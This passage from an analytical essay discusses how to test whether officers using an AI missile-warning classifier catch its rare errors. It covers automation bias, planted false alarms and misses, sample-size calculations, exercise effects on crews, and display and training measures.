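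The US Air Force has mostly publicised how the software in its recent trials compares with people. In a September 2025 experiment, the best AI tools produced battle plans in under a minute, and 97% of the plans were viable, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training does not typically cover such a scenario and that the result is for the best of several tools. In a summer 2025 experiment, the software was only as accurate as people, as the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports. None of these figures measures how well officers could pick out the bad plans, which at 97% viability would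 be about three in every hundred.

### Why people miss rare events

People often miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools, a task that resembled baggage screening. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People had become used to answering "nothing there", although the images were no harder to search.

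An accurate warning tool could make officers less likely to catch its errors. If the satellite tool meets its limit, it will raise about one false alarm a decade, so most officers will never see one on duty. Missed attacks would be even rarer. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This finding gives some experimental support to Scharre's worry that years of good performance could make crews complacent, though it doesn't come from nuclear warning.

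### A test for the satellite tool

For the main test, evaluators could randomly assign qualified warning officers to one of three groups. The first would use the present system, the second would also see the tool's classification and confidence, and the third would see an explanation as well. All three would have the same sensor data. The evaluators would also run the tool by itself on the same events to check whether the officers improve on its answers or make them worse.

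The events need four combinations of truth and output:

| Event | Tool's answer | Correct response | What a mistake would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight on high cloud | Attack (planted false alarm) | Reject the alarm | Over-reliance |
| Simulated attack | Harmless, or no alert (planted miss) | Report the attack | Over-reliance, by omission |
| Simulated attack | Attack | Report the attack | Under-reliance |
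| Sunlight on high cloud | Harmless | Dismiss the event | Under-reliance |

The correct answers matter as much as the planted errors, because an officer who rejected everything the tool reported would get a perfect score on false alarms if the test included no correct answers.

Most planted errors should leave a clue that an officer could find in time, such as a second satellite that detects nothing. The evaluators should also include a few errors with no such clue. Nobody could fairly expect an officer to get those right, but a good officer would report medium confidence instead of high.

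Officers would have about three minutes to make their first report. They should work full simulated shifts, including nights, with routine phone calls and faults to deal with. At 1,000 ambiguous events a year, a crew would see about one in every eight-hour shift. Running twenty in an afternoon would be much cheaper but would remove the boredom that makes rare errors easy to miss. Evaluators should plant errors at different points in the shift and compare results from the first and last hours.

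Before the test starts, the program office should set pass marks for both kinds of error. It might require officers with the tool to reject at least 80% of planted false alarms and to report at least as many simulated attacks as officers without it. Otherwise, a developer could call the tool a success because officers rejected more false alarms, even if they had also become less likely to believe real warnings.

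### How many officers the test needs

Suppose officers who see only the tool's answer reject 60% of planted false alarms, and the program office hopes that an explanation will raise this to 80%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such an improvement (the test's power) and a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. If each officer judges one planted false alarm, the number needed in each arm is:

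n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)²

The 0.7 is the average of the two rates, the 1.96 comes from the chosen error rate, and the 0.84 comes from the chosen power. The result is about 81.2, so the office needs 82 officers per arm, or 246 for all three. If it wants to compare every pair of arms, it should use a lower error rate for each comparison, which raises the number to about 109 per arm. If each crew gives one joint answer, the office needs that many crews rather than that many officers.

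Few warning centres could spare that many. The most efficient design has each officer work both with and without the explanation, on different events and in random order. If each officer judged eight planted false alarms under each condition, about 17 officers would give similar power, assuming that the benefit varied between officers with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. But each officer would face 16 false alarms, more than anyone would expect to see in a career, and at one per shift the test would take each officer at least 16 shifts. The office has to choose between statistical power and keeping false alarms realistically rare. A reasonable compromise is to give a few officers many events, and then give the other crews only one or two each.

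Trainees and retired officers could help find flaws in the display before the main test. They should not supply the final result, because the gap between the cadets and the public suggests that different groups may rely on the same tool differently. If only 15 qualified crews exist and 12 reject a planted false alarm, the 95% confidence interval for the rejection rate runs from about 52% to 96%. That range includes both 60% and 80%, so the office should report that it cannot tell whether the tool met the requirement.

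### When crews know it is an exercise

Airport security services can insert fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners check on duty, but a warning centre has to keep simulated attacks off its live displays. Crews will therefore usually know they are in an exercise.

An officer who thinks that half of all exercises contain an attack has good reason to believe an alarm during one. With that base rate and the satellite tool's error rates, an alarm has a 99.99% chance of being real, compared with about 1% in peacetime. Crews in an exercise may therefore accept more false alarms and miss fewer attacks than they would on an ordinary night. Being watched might also make them check more carefully, while knowing that nobody will launch anything could make them quicker to report high confidence.

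Evaluators can reduce these effects by running many uneventful shifts and not telling crews how many shifts will include an attack. They should still tell crews that they are in a simulator, because a crew that believed an attack was real might alert others. Comparisons between arms of the test are more trustworthy than absolute rates, because all the arms share an artificial setting. Evaluators can also compare officers' habits in the simulator with their habits on live duty. If officers open the second satellite's data for 90% of ambiguous events in the simulator but only 40% on duty, the test probably overstates how many errors they would catch on duty.

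### Measures that could reduce errors

**Recording one's own judgement first.** The officer looks at the sensor data and enters a provisional answer before seeing the tool's. Kahn and colleagues cite Romeo and Conti's review as showing that the best design measures make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. This step does both, and it gives evaluators the data for the two reliance rates. It takes time, however, and an officer who has committed to an answer may be slow to abandon it, so evaluators should check that the step doesn't increase under-reliance.

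The display could put each sensor's reading beside the tool's answer and mark any conflict. The evidence for this is mainly historical, as in June 1980, when disagreement between sensors helped officers reject false alarms. Evaluators can test the display by giving some crews a single merged score and others the separate readings, then planting an error that only one sensor reveals. Crews should also practise with a sensor that has no view of the object, so they do not mistake missing data for disagreement.

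**Training on the tool's failures.** Officers could practise on recorded or planted errors by the tool, then review the ones they missed. The West Point results are encouraging but do not isolate the effect of training. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introduction to AI might make sceptical officers overconfident, though they compared different people rather than following the same people through a course. A program office could test officers before training, directly afterwards and six months later.

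Training should include the tool's actual test results. The cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the public's behaviour hardly changed. Trained officers may therefore take such claims seriously. Telling them that the tool has passed extensive testing, but not that nobody has tested it in a crisis, could increase the over-reliance that the training is supposed to reduce.

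In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this finding is also exploratory. For missile warning, the tool could line up tracks and measure speeds while officers judged whether the event was an attack. The tool would then give no overall verdict for officers to defer to, but they could still accept a wrong track or speed, so testers should also plant errors in those.
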